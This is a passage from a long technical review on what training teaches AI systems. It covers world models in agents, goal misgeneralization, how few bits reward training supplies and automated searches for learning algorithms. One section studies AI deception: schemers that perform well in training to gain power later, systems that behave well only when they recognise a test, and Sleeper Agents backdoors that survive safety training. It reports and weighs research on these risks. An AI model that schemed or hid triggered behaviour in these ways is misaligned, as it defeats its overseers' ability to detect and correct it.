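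The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent has at least two actions and can get from any situation to any other. The agent sees the whole situation and doesn't act at random. For every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

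√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle 101 sub-goals and 0.02 if it can handle 1,001. For very rare transitions, the error can still be large relative to P. In an experiment with 20 situations and five actions, the average error fell at about the rate the formula predicts, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe and to agents that act at random, provided that δ is below 1/2.

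Goals that depend only on the next step don't have this effect. Richens and colleagues constructed a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices carry no information about those probabilities.

The theorem is compatible with the argument about reward because it limits which policies can succeed but doesn't distinguish between implementations of the same policy. One agent might plan with an explicit model while another looks up stored responses, and the same probabilities could be recovered from both. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem is also compatible with the results on orbits, because the two papers define a world model differently. Richens and colleagues require something close to accurate predictions of the next position, while Vafa and colleagues looked for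 the masses, velocities and forces behind those positions.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Goals can be just as ambiguous as mechanisms. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. The failure became less common when a small share of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

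In one experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem. Following colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the agent's preference for colour must have come from its inductive bias.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) later described a similar failure. An agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner too and collected penalties.

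An agent may also have more than one goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze-solving network trained in mazes with cheese near the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the agent by changing them. The network had therefore not simply learned one goal or the other.

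Moving the coin or the cheese exposes these failures, but only if someone thinks to move them. A system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would be much harder to catch.

### Do deceptive candidates outnumber honest ones?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers AI systems that have long-term goals and understand their own training. He calls such a system a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later. An honest system that performs equally well because it wants to do the task would earn the same reward.

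According to the counting argument, an honest system needs one of a few specific goals, while almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to perform well. Many more schemers than honest systems therefore fit the training reward, so training will probably produce a schemer. This conclusion assumes training is about equally likely to find each candidate. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, that there are many ways to be a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless something about training makes it unlikely. He also considers reasons to doubt that training would produce a schemer, such as the extra computation a schemer needs for planning. He estimates the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

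In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise, because functions that fit the training data and fail on everything else vastly outnumber those that succeed. But trained networks do generalise when the target is simple, as in the experiment with seven binary inputs.

A count is therefore of little use without a measure, a weight for each candidate that reflects how likely training is to find it. Equal weights are hard to justify because the result depends on what one counts. Counting individual goals makes schemers more probable, but counting only two types of system, honest and deceptive, gives each a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate goal component into which training could insert any goal. They put the probability of scheming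 emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that one should count programs instead of functions and give shorter programs more weight. Memorised answers take many bits to specify, so this measure correctly favours networks that generalise. One can then ask how much weight it gives to schemers.

By this reply, the number of schemers doesn't settle which kind of system is learned. Suppose that about a million (2^20) schemers and one honest system fit the reward. If each schemer takes 25 more bits to specify than the honest system, each has 2^(−25) of the honest system's weight, and together they have 1/32 of it. If each takes only ten more bits, together they have 1,024 times the honest system's weight. Nobody has measured these lengths for real systems.

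Program length may also be the wrong measure. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an online post from 2022, argues that training adjusts a network with a fixed amount of computation, so there is little reason to expect it to favour a short program that takes a long time to run. One commenter replied that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible weights. Another answered with an example about matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Each behaviour that loses information about the original list takes up more of the space than any single behaviour that preserves it, yet a random matrix almost certainly preserves the information. The total space occupied by each group matters, and that depends on both the number of behaviours in the group and how much space each one takes up.

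Belrose and Pope's objection refutes the strict counting argument, but it doesn't show that schemers are rare. Their estimate of 0.1 per cent and Carlsmith's of 25 per cent each depend on an unmeasured weighting.

The evidence is better on whether further training would remove a deceptive mechanism. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Later safety training, including reward training, often left the triggered behaviour in place, especially in the largest models. If the trigger never appears during safety training, a model with the hidden behaviour earns the same reward as one without it. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a mechanism, because the researchers put it there deliberately.

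## Why can language models learn from so few bits of reward?

A base model has billions of weights, and reward training gives it at most about one bit per attempt. That is far too little information to choose the weights from scratch, yet a few hundred updates can turn a model that rarely solves a kind of problem into one that usually does. This is possible mostly because pretraining has already supplied nearly all the information needed to choose the weights. Researchers still disagree about whether reward adds new abilities or only makes the base model's existing ones more reliable.

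### How many bits a training run supplies

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it predicts each token of a text and then sees the actual one, so every token is a labelled example. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates how much information each example provides. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. It takes about 11 bits if the model knows how common each token is, and about 3 if the model also makes good use of the preceding text.

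In reward training, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass-or-fail verdict. A verdict provides at most one bit of information, so the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less than in pretraining. On a programming task that takes a million tokens, it gets about 3 million times less. A verdict provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, and at any other success rate it provides less.

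*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the bits of reward in whole training runs. In one run, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so it received at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, received at most 5.3 million. Specifying a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits, which is 400,000 times the first run's maximum.

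Still, 320,000 bits could in principle single out one candidate among 2^320,000. Whether that is enough depends on how many candidates training must choose among. Researchers can reduce that number by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while freezing the rest of the model. The standard method, LoRA, replaces each grid of weights W with W + AB, where A is a tall, narrow grid and B is a short, wide one. At rank 1, the smallest setting, A is a single column and B is a single row, so a 4,096 by 4,096 grid needs 8,192 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million.

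A rank-1 adapter for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits in the verdicts. Thinking Machines found that reward training with this adapter worked as well as training all 8 billion weights. In supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token, small adapters did worse than full training once the data exceeded what they could hold.

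### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the adapter far smaller in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method finds the directions in which each weight grid stretches its input most, then recombines them through fixed random grids using a few trained numbers. Different parts of the model can share these numbers, so the whole adapter can be a single number.

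The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. When they trained just 13 parameters, totalling 26 bytes, the model reached 91 per cent accuracy with reward training but only 83 per cent with supervised training. With 120 parameters, it reached 95 per cent with reward training and 84 per cent with supervised training.

How much the model gained depends on its starting score, which is uncertain. The paper's text gives 76 per cent, but its results table gives 88.2 per cent for this model and 76.0 per cent for a smaller one with 3 billion parameters. The 88.2 per cent may not describe the Instruct version either, because the table's starting scores come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained base models. The developer's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives 91.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Its mathematics and coding scores for that model match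 those of the Instruct version in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), so the 91.6 per cent is also for the Instruct version. Training 13 parameters therefore added about 15 points, about 4 points or nothing, depending on which starting score is right.

The same doubt applies to harder problems. On 500 problems from the MATH test, training 13 parameters raised the score from 64.6 to 74.6 per cent, but the model's developer reports 75.5 per cent on MATH without this training. Such scores can change considerably with the prompt and the method of extracting answers. The training may have raised the score partly by making the model write its answers in the required format.

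The comparison between the two kinds of training is more reliable because it uses the same test for both sets of models. On that test, training 13 numbers also brought the model to within about 5 per cent of the result from training every weight.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers have 2^208 possible settings, so the training chose among at most that many models. This is few enough for the bound for imperfect candidates to be useful. With 7,500 training problems, it guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that accuracy on new problems is at most about 10 percentage points below accuracy on the training problems. But the bound requires that the set of possible models not depend on the training problems, so it wouldn't hold if the pretraining data included them. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have been trained on similar examples.

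A small space is useful only if it contains a good candidate. Here, adjusting thirteen numbers can produce a model that solves word problems because the billions of frozen weights already hold most of what the task requires. The same adjustment to an untrained network would almost certainly never work. Morris and colleagues propose that the model already contains the knowledge and that training only has to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance, which fits this explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models.

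### What coverage is worth

Suppose a question has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible answers of that length. A model that writes random tokens would need about that many attempts to succeed once, while a base model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs about 1,000 attempts. Specifying the answer takes 312 bits. Pretraining has already supplied 302 of them, so reward has to supply only the other 10.

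*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) describes training a base model with 3 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 3, 6, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to make 952. At first the model solved only about 2.5 per cent. But each update used 16 attempts at each of 512 puzzles, so the first batch would have contained about 200 successes to learn from. After 150 to 200 updates, the model solved about 74 per cent.

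Heckel and colleagues then changed the weighting in GRPO, the standard training method, so that wrong answers count against the model even when all 16 attempts fail. Accuracy rose to about 80 per cent. The change made no noticeable difference for models that already succeeded 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

Low coverage also slows learning after the first success. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write the gradient for one question as

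J(1 − J) × (g⁺ − g⁻),

where J is the model's probability of success. The vector g⁺ is the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make a successful response more likely, and g⁻ is the same average for failures. The factor J(1 − J) is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time but only 0.001 when it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If the difference between g⁺ and g⁻ stays the same size, plain gradient training takes about nine times as long to reach 50 per cent from 1 in 1,000 as from 1 in 100. GRPO divides the rewards by their spread, which reduces the ratio to about three.

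### Verdicts and samples

A learner can reduce the number of verdicts it needs by choosing carefully which responses to submit, but it still has to generate the responses it chooses from. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) therefore separately count the responses that a learner submits for reward and the responses that it samples from the model, using the second number as their measure of computation.

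The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the ideal policy's probability for a response and the base model's. As in Dymetman's analysis, the ideal policy maximises reward minus a penalty, β × KL, for moving away from the base model. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer 1 time in 1,000, rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000, and so gives it about 96 per cent of the time. The coverage coefficient is about 960. If the base model's probability were 1 in 10^94, the ideal policy would still almost never give the correct answer, because the odds would increase by only the same factor.

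A common training method that samples from its current policy and reinforces whatever works may need at least as many verdicts as the coverage coefficient. Foster and colleagues cite an exploring method that needs only about

d² log(1/δ) / ε²

verdicts, where d is the number of features that describe a response, ε the acceptable shortfall and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Coverage doesn't appear in this formula. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, for example, the rewards of ten suitably different responses determine the weights. The learner can then predict the reward of any other response without submitting it.

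A learner that can predict which responses would be good still has to generate one. Foster and colleagues proved that any learner that gets its responses by sampling must, in the worst case, draw roughly as many samples as the smaller of the coverage coefficient and e^(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs close to the minimum number of verdicts, and the number of samples it draws grows only as a power of the coverage coefficient and the number of verdicts. Better pretraining therefore mainly reduces computation in this setting, because a learner that explores well needs few verdicts regardless of how good its pretraining was.

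The theorems cover policies that multiply the base model's probabilities by an exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, as in a network where training changes only the last layer. Under further assumptions, a learner that explores one token at a time can rely on coverage of single tokens, which is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole responses, as with the digits of the lock.

### Few bits, but about success

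Coverage explains why a model has successes to learn from, but not why supervised training did worse than reward training with 13 parameters, even though each example answer contains far more information than a verdict. Morris and colleagues suggest that most of that information is irrelevant. At 3 bits per token, a 200-token solution carries about 600 bits, and many of them concern word choices, such as "so" or "therefore". Supervised training penalises a model for failing to predict those words, just as it does for the numbers.

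A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, which indicates whether the attempt succeeded. When a model makes several attempts at a problem, whatever helps it succeed appears more often in the successful attempts, so training reinforces it. Wording that makes no difference appears equally often in successes and failures, so its effects tend to cancel over many attempts. An adapter that can store only 208 bits can therefore use them for what matters to the task.

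Counting bits per token therefore compares two different kinds of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative partly accepts this, noting that the exact wording of a hastily written online comment is worth little, while success or failure is nearly always relevant. The argument about relevance also predicts that a few bits will be enough if a small change to the base model would make it succeed, but not if the model still has to learn a language or a body of facts.

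The difference in information between seeing the right answer and receiving a reward is greatest when the model is very unlikely to guess correctly. Suppose the right answer is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 50,000. Seeing that answer provides 15.6 bits, while finding out whether the model's own guess is right provides about 0.0003 bits on average. A model therefore needs pretraining, or some other source of examples, before it can learn efficiently from reward.

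The 13-parameter experiment fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. The supervised models learned from solutions they hadn't written, so they also had to imitate an unfamiliar style. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might change if the supervised models trained on their own outputs. That comparison would separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the style.

Information about success on one task may be of little use for others. The Oxford Martin article hypothesizes that reward training produces deep ability in the areas that developers train, with less improvement elsewhere. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty, whereas reward training covers only tasks that someone has built a checker for.

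### Does reward only sharpen the base model?

Reward training might never add a new ability if it can only reinforce responses that the base model already produces. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A reward-trained model usually does better at k = 1. If the base model catches up when both get hundreds of attempts, training has made the model succeed more often without expanding the set of problems it can solve.

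*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with more attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

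Training can reduce pass@k even when it raises the average success rate. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10 per cent of attempts and another on 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first on 95 per cent and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 6 to 47.5 per cent, but with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

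Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score when a checker looks only at the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that the models solved on fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one attempt. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

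Researchers have found that distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, can extend the set of problems the weaker model solves. This makes sense because the stronger model's answers provide bits of information at every token and can contain steps that the weaker model would almost never try.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems. A small base model failed all of them when it always chose its most probable next token, but solved them after reward training. When it sampled responses randomly instead, the base model was right 23.5 per cent of the time and solved each one within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the improvement from short training to better formatting, but finds a modest gain in reasoning after longer training.

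### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on their answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on 500 problems from the MATH test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were based on the correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain had to come from the model or the training method.

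Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to a rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can change before the model draws new samples. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, but the upper limit for a token at 90 per cent is 108 per cent, which it can never reach. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often. The limit can stop either token from falling further, but it can stop only the rare one from rising, so on balance the common token becomes more probable.

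Training on random rewards strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing program code that it never runs, and random rewards raised the share of its answers containing such code from 65 to more than 90 per cent. If these answers are right more often than others, accuracy rises even though the model has learned nothing from the reward. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

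Other researchers explain the gain differently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates shortcuts to answers that Qwen had memorised. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that random rewards with the limit mainly change how varied the model's responses are. Its training problems don't appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so memorisation of those problems is unlikely to explain its results, but the model could still have memorised test problems.

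Some of the reported gain may also come from underestimating the starting model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven papers on reward training, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Many of the papers' scores were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model. Better prompts, suitable sampling settings and more careful reading of answers could have produced the same improvement without any training.

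An improvement on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from its rewards. A researcher can check this by repeating the training with random rewards and with a model from another family. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its main reward experiments because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its math. Real rewards still seem to matter, since they raised Qwen's score by about 8 points more than random rewards did and also helped models that random rewards did not.

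### How a rare response can take over

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that reward training can first narrow a model's abilities and later extend them. They analyse the choice of a single token. The model turns a score for each token into a probability, and training changes the score of token v on average by an amount proportional to

π(v) × [(1 − π(v))A(v) − Σ π(u)A(u)],

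where π(v) is the token's current probability, A(v) is how much better than average the result is when the model chooses it, and the sum covers all other tokens u. Because of the factor π(v), training hardly changes the score of a rare token, however good it is.

Suppose a model must choose among three methods. It uses a fair method, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time, on 60 per cent of attempts. It uses a useless method on 39 per cent of attempts and the best method, which always works, on 1 per cent. Its average success rate is 43 per cent. The formula gives changes proportional to 0.162 for the fair method, −0.168 for the useless one and 0.006 for the best one. The fair method gains so much that the probability of the best one falls at first.

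Once the useless method has gone, if the model uses the fair method 99 per cent of the time and the best one 1 per cent, its average success rate is 70.3 per cent. The fair method succeeds slightly less often than that, so its score now falls while the score of the best method rises. With further training, the best method can replace it.

This only happens if the best method survives the first stage and still appears in the model's attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of using that method, about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts will include it. If the chance is one in a million, the model will almost never try it, so reward can't reinforce it. Yao and colleagues propose learning only from attempts that score below their group's average, which makes failures less likely without concentrating probability on one successful answer. In their experiments, this improved performance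 while preserving most of the base model's variety.

The analysis explains how short and long training could give opposite results, but it treats each token separately and so leaves out how a change at one step affects later steps. The paper also cites experiments in which prolonged training led models to new kinds of solutions.

### Problems that only the trained model solves

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) concludes that reward training mostly helps models finish their answers and succeed more reliably, and rarely lets them solve new problems. It cites an earlier study that gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem on two mathematics tests. Only 0 to 1 per cent of the problems were solved by the reward-trained model but not by the base model.

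*AuXSpec* (2026) found a much larger effect in a different task, which was to turn descriptions of what a program should do into formal conditions that a computer can check. The starting model had 27 billion parameters and had already received supervised training. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, it solved 85.7 per cent, while the reward-trained version solved 96.3 per cent. The reward-trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved. It also solved more problems with eight attempts at each than the starting model did with 256.

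These results contradict the claim that a starting model always catches up within a few hundred attempts, but they don't show that the 33 problems were impossible for it. A model that solves a problem on 1.2 per cent of attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so the starting model's success rate on most of these problems was probably below 1.2 per cent. The gap also narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points as attempts doubled from 128 to 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

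Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes all 20 about once in a million attempts, so its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts (pass@256) is about 0.02 per cent. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99 per cent, the model solves the problem in 82 per cent of attempts. Judged by pass@256, the model would seem to have gained a new ability, even though the base model could already perform every step.

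Rewarding complete solutions would almost never start this improvement, but practice on shorter problems could, as it did in *h1*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a curriculum can train a model to do things its base model could not. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes reward training as contributing a few decisions that the base model would not make. Such a small change could take very few bits to specify and still determine whether a long solution succeeds.

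## Can a search guided by reward discover a learning algorithm?

In a search for learning algorithms, each candidate is itself a learner, so scoring it means training it on some task and measuring how well it does. Each piece of feedback therefore requires a whole training run. The score is usually a number, such as an average error or a total reward, which doesn't show which part of the candidate was responsible for the result.

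Levin search covers every possible learning algorithm, but it is far too slow to use. Practical methods fix part of the design in advance and search for the rest. Some have rediscovered well-known algorithms, and at least one has found a rule that outperforms many human-designed ones. Researchers disagree about how much credit belongs to the search and how much to the people who set it up.

### Starting from empty programs

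In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) fixed as little in advance as they could. Each candidate is a short program with three parts. "Setup" prepares the memory, "Predict" turns an input into an answer, and "Learn" changes the memory once the correct answer is available. The programs can use 65 mathematical operations of a kind people typically learn by the end of high school, excluding derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. The researchers fixed the three-part layout, the order in which the parts run and the way of scoring predictions.

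Good programs are very rare in this space. The researchers first looked for programs that could learn a simple weighted sum better than a standard linear model. They allowed only the necessary operations and set the program's length to that of a known solution. Even so, only about one random program in 10 million was good enough, and on other simple tasks the figure was as low as one in 10^12. By Boopathy and colleagues' measure, these tasks require about 23 and 40 bits of bias.

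Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the weighted-sum task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. The method keeps a population of 100 to 1,000 programs. It repeatedly picks ten at random, copies the best of them with a small random change, adds the copy to the population and removes the oldest program. Evolution could build on programs that were only partly right, which a search for a parity rule cannot do. In one run, empty programs evolved into a linear model that learned by gradient descent, and later into a more accurate program.

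The search could fail many times because each test took less than a millisecond. One processor core evaluated 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly because the search detected programs that behaved like earlier ones and reused the earlier scores. At that rate, 10,000 processes running for five days can evaluate roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs.

The evolved program depended on how many tasks the researchers used for scoring. They generated each task's data with a small neural network that had random weights. When they scored programs on one such network, the evolved program had that network's weights hard-coded. When they used many networks with different weights, stored weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a 14-instruction program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a neural network. However, the researchers had again supplied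 only relevant operations and fixed the program's length.

They removed those restrictions for tasks that required telling apart two classes of CIFAR-10 photograph. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a two-layer neural network on new pairs of classes. On full-size images, the best program was right 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for the network and 77.7 per cent for a linear model. It used several known techniques, such as combining the weights from different stages of training. But the search couldn't have discovered convolution, a basic part of many image-recognition networks, because the programming language couldn't express it.

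### Searching inside a human-written algorithm

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for algorithms that learn from reward, which take much longer to test. They kept everything in an existing algorithm, DQN, except the formula for its loss. A DQN agent predicts how much future reward each action will bring and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It stores its experiences and adjusts its network to reduce the loss, which measures how far off its predictions are. Candidate formulas could contain up to 20 operations from a list of 26.

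DQN's own loss is δ², where

δ = Q − (r + γ × Q′).

Q is the prediction for the action the agent took, r is the reward it received, and Q′ is its highest prediction for the next situation. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If Q is 10, r is 1, Q′ is 8 and γ is 0.9, then δ is 1.8 and the loss is 3.24. This method, called temporal-difference learning, lets an agent improve its predictions after every step instead of waiting for the final outcome.

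Starting from random formulas, the search rediscovered this loss when the researchers scored candidates on two simple control tasks. When they used only one task, balancing a pole on a cart, it found a version without the discount factor γ. Both formulas earned the highest possible score on the tasks used to select them, so adding γ could not have raised the pole-balancing score.

Starting from DQN instead of random formulas raised the final training score by 40 per cent. It also led to a new loss, DQNReg, which is δ² + 0.1 × Q. The extra term penalises high predictions. For any fixed target, the loss is lowest when Q is 0.05 below the target, so the agent learns to predict slightly too little reward, and the shortfalls add up over successive steps. This counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate future reward. The search had used only simple grid worlds and pole-balancing, but DQNReg also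 did better than DQN on all four Atari games reported. In Road Runner, it scored 65,516 to DQN's 39,544.

The search ran on 300 processors for about 72 hours and tested around 20,000 formulas, averaging just over one processor-hour each. One AutoML-Zero processor could test at least 7 million programs in an hour. By the end of the search, about 70 per cent of proposed formulas were equivalent to earlier ones, so the search could reuse the earlier scores. A quick pole-balancing test eliminated about 40 per cent of the rest, leaving about 18 in every 100 proposals that needed full training.

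### A neural network as the learning rule

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) noted that it was still an open question whether a search could find alternatives to ideas as basic as temporal-difference learning. Later, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula for the loss with a neural network, called the meta-network, which takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. Some of the predictions have no preset meaning, so the search can determine what the agent predicts.

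The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn by a random rule. Hundreds of agents train in parallel, each in its own environment. The researchers then calculate a meta-gradient, which estimates how each weight in the meta-network should change to make the agents perform better. This gives the search much more information than one score per training run, but it requires that small changes to the rule have gradual effects. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, add that meta-gradients can vanish or explode over long stretches of training, so they usually cover only short ones, which biases the result.

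The first rule, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. It outperformed many human-designed rules on Atari and also worked well on unfamiliar games with very different images and controls. Oh and colleagues found that adding more environments, and more varied ones, made the rule stronger. Some of the predictions with no preset meaning came to indicate upcoming large rewards, or how random the agent's choices would be.

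A search space for learning algorithms has to be broad enough to contain new ideas but narrow and smooth enough to search. AutoML-Zero has a very broad space, but good programs are so rare in it that every test has to be tiny. The space of loss formulas is narrow enough to allow slow tests, but it contains only variations on one kind of agent. The meta-network can express far more rules than a 20-operation formula, and it can be searched with gradients. It still excludes radically different approaches to learning from reward, so someone would have to design a new space to include them. It also takes the reward as given, although designing a good reward is often one of the hardest parts of a real task.

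### How much of the design comes from people?

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that people will have to design most of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as capable as people at a wide range of tasks. Some researchers expect an automated search to produce AGI without anyone understanding the design, much as evolution produced the human brain. Byrnes objects that a single run of a learner that can build up an understanding of the world from scratch might take weeks or months. A search could then test only a few versions and would get perhaps dozens of bits of information, which is enough to adjust the settings of a human-designed algorithm but not to design a new one.

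A commenter replied that Co-Reyes and colleagues' search had invented temporal-difference learning. Byrnes answered that running the resulting algorithm would first require writing thousands of lines of code based on human knowledge. The search contributed only the loss function, which he tentatively put at no more than 104 bits. The researchers had deliberately chosen a language that could express existing algorithms, so temporal-difference learning was among the candidates.

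The figure of 104 bits may be too low. Choosing one of 26 operations for each of 20 positions takes 94 bits, and the search also has to choose each operation's inputs. But many formulas are equivalent, which lowers the figure. The exact number hardly matters, since even a few hundred bits is far less than thousands of lines of code contain. The search may also have supplied much less information than the formula contains. Picking the best of 20,000 random formulas supplies only about 14 bits. Evolution can supply more, because each round builds on earlier ones.

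A shortage of bits limits how complicated a discovered algorithm can be, but not how good it is. Byrnes argues that learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, unlike image classifiers, which must store many details about how things look. If he is right, a good learning algorithm may take few bits to specify. The backpropagation program that an evolutionary search found had 14 instructions, which would take 280 bits at 20 bits each. Byrnes accepts that such searches could contribute to AGI, but doubts that they could produce a complicated learner whose workings nobody understands.

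The rule that Oh and colleagues found in 2025 is harder to fit into this account. It is a neural network rather than a readable formula, and the meta-gradient gave the search more information than a single score would have. But people still designed the agents and decided what the meta-network could control. The agents also learned to play games, which takes much less time than building a general understanding of the world.

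Other commenters pointed out that machine learning already relies on automated search far more than other kinds of engineering do. Training finds a model's weights, and models had improved greatly with little change to the training algorithm. One commenter expected people to specify a few large modules at most, because the trend had been to leave more of the structure to training. Byrnes replied that people had also kept inventing better algorithms and network designs, such as the transformer. Both trends are real, so neither is enough to determine how much a future search will have to discover. Another commenter agreed that progress in searching for learning algorithms had been weak, but took this mainly as evidence of how much computation the search would need, suggesting that a fully automated route to AGI might take 10^33 operations instead of 10^28.

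They also disagreed about how efficiently a discovered algorithm would run, though neither offered measurements. A network that needs to store data or sort a list might have to do so by multiplying matrices, while a programmer would use the computer's memory or an ordinary sorting program. Byrnes expected this to slow the network down by many orders of magnitude. A commenter expected a slowdown of much less than a factor of ten for nearly any useful algorithm, if the network's design suited the hardware.

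### Learning without changing the weights

Commenters also argued that ordinary training had already discovered learning algorithms. GPT-3 can read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it, or work out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Its weights stay fixed while it does this, so whatever it learns must be in its activations, the temporary values it computes. Byrnes doubted that activations alone could support a large body of new knowledge, such as a course in linear algebra, where each idea builds on earlier ones. One commenter suggested that the model could use an external memory.

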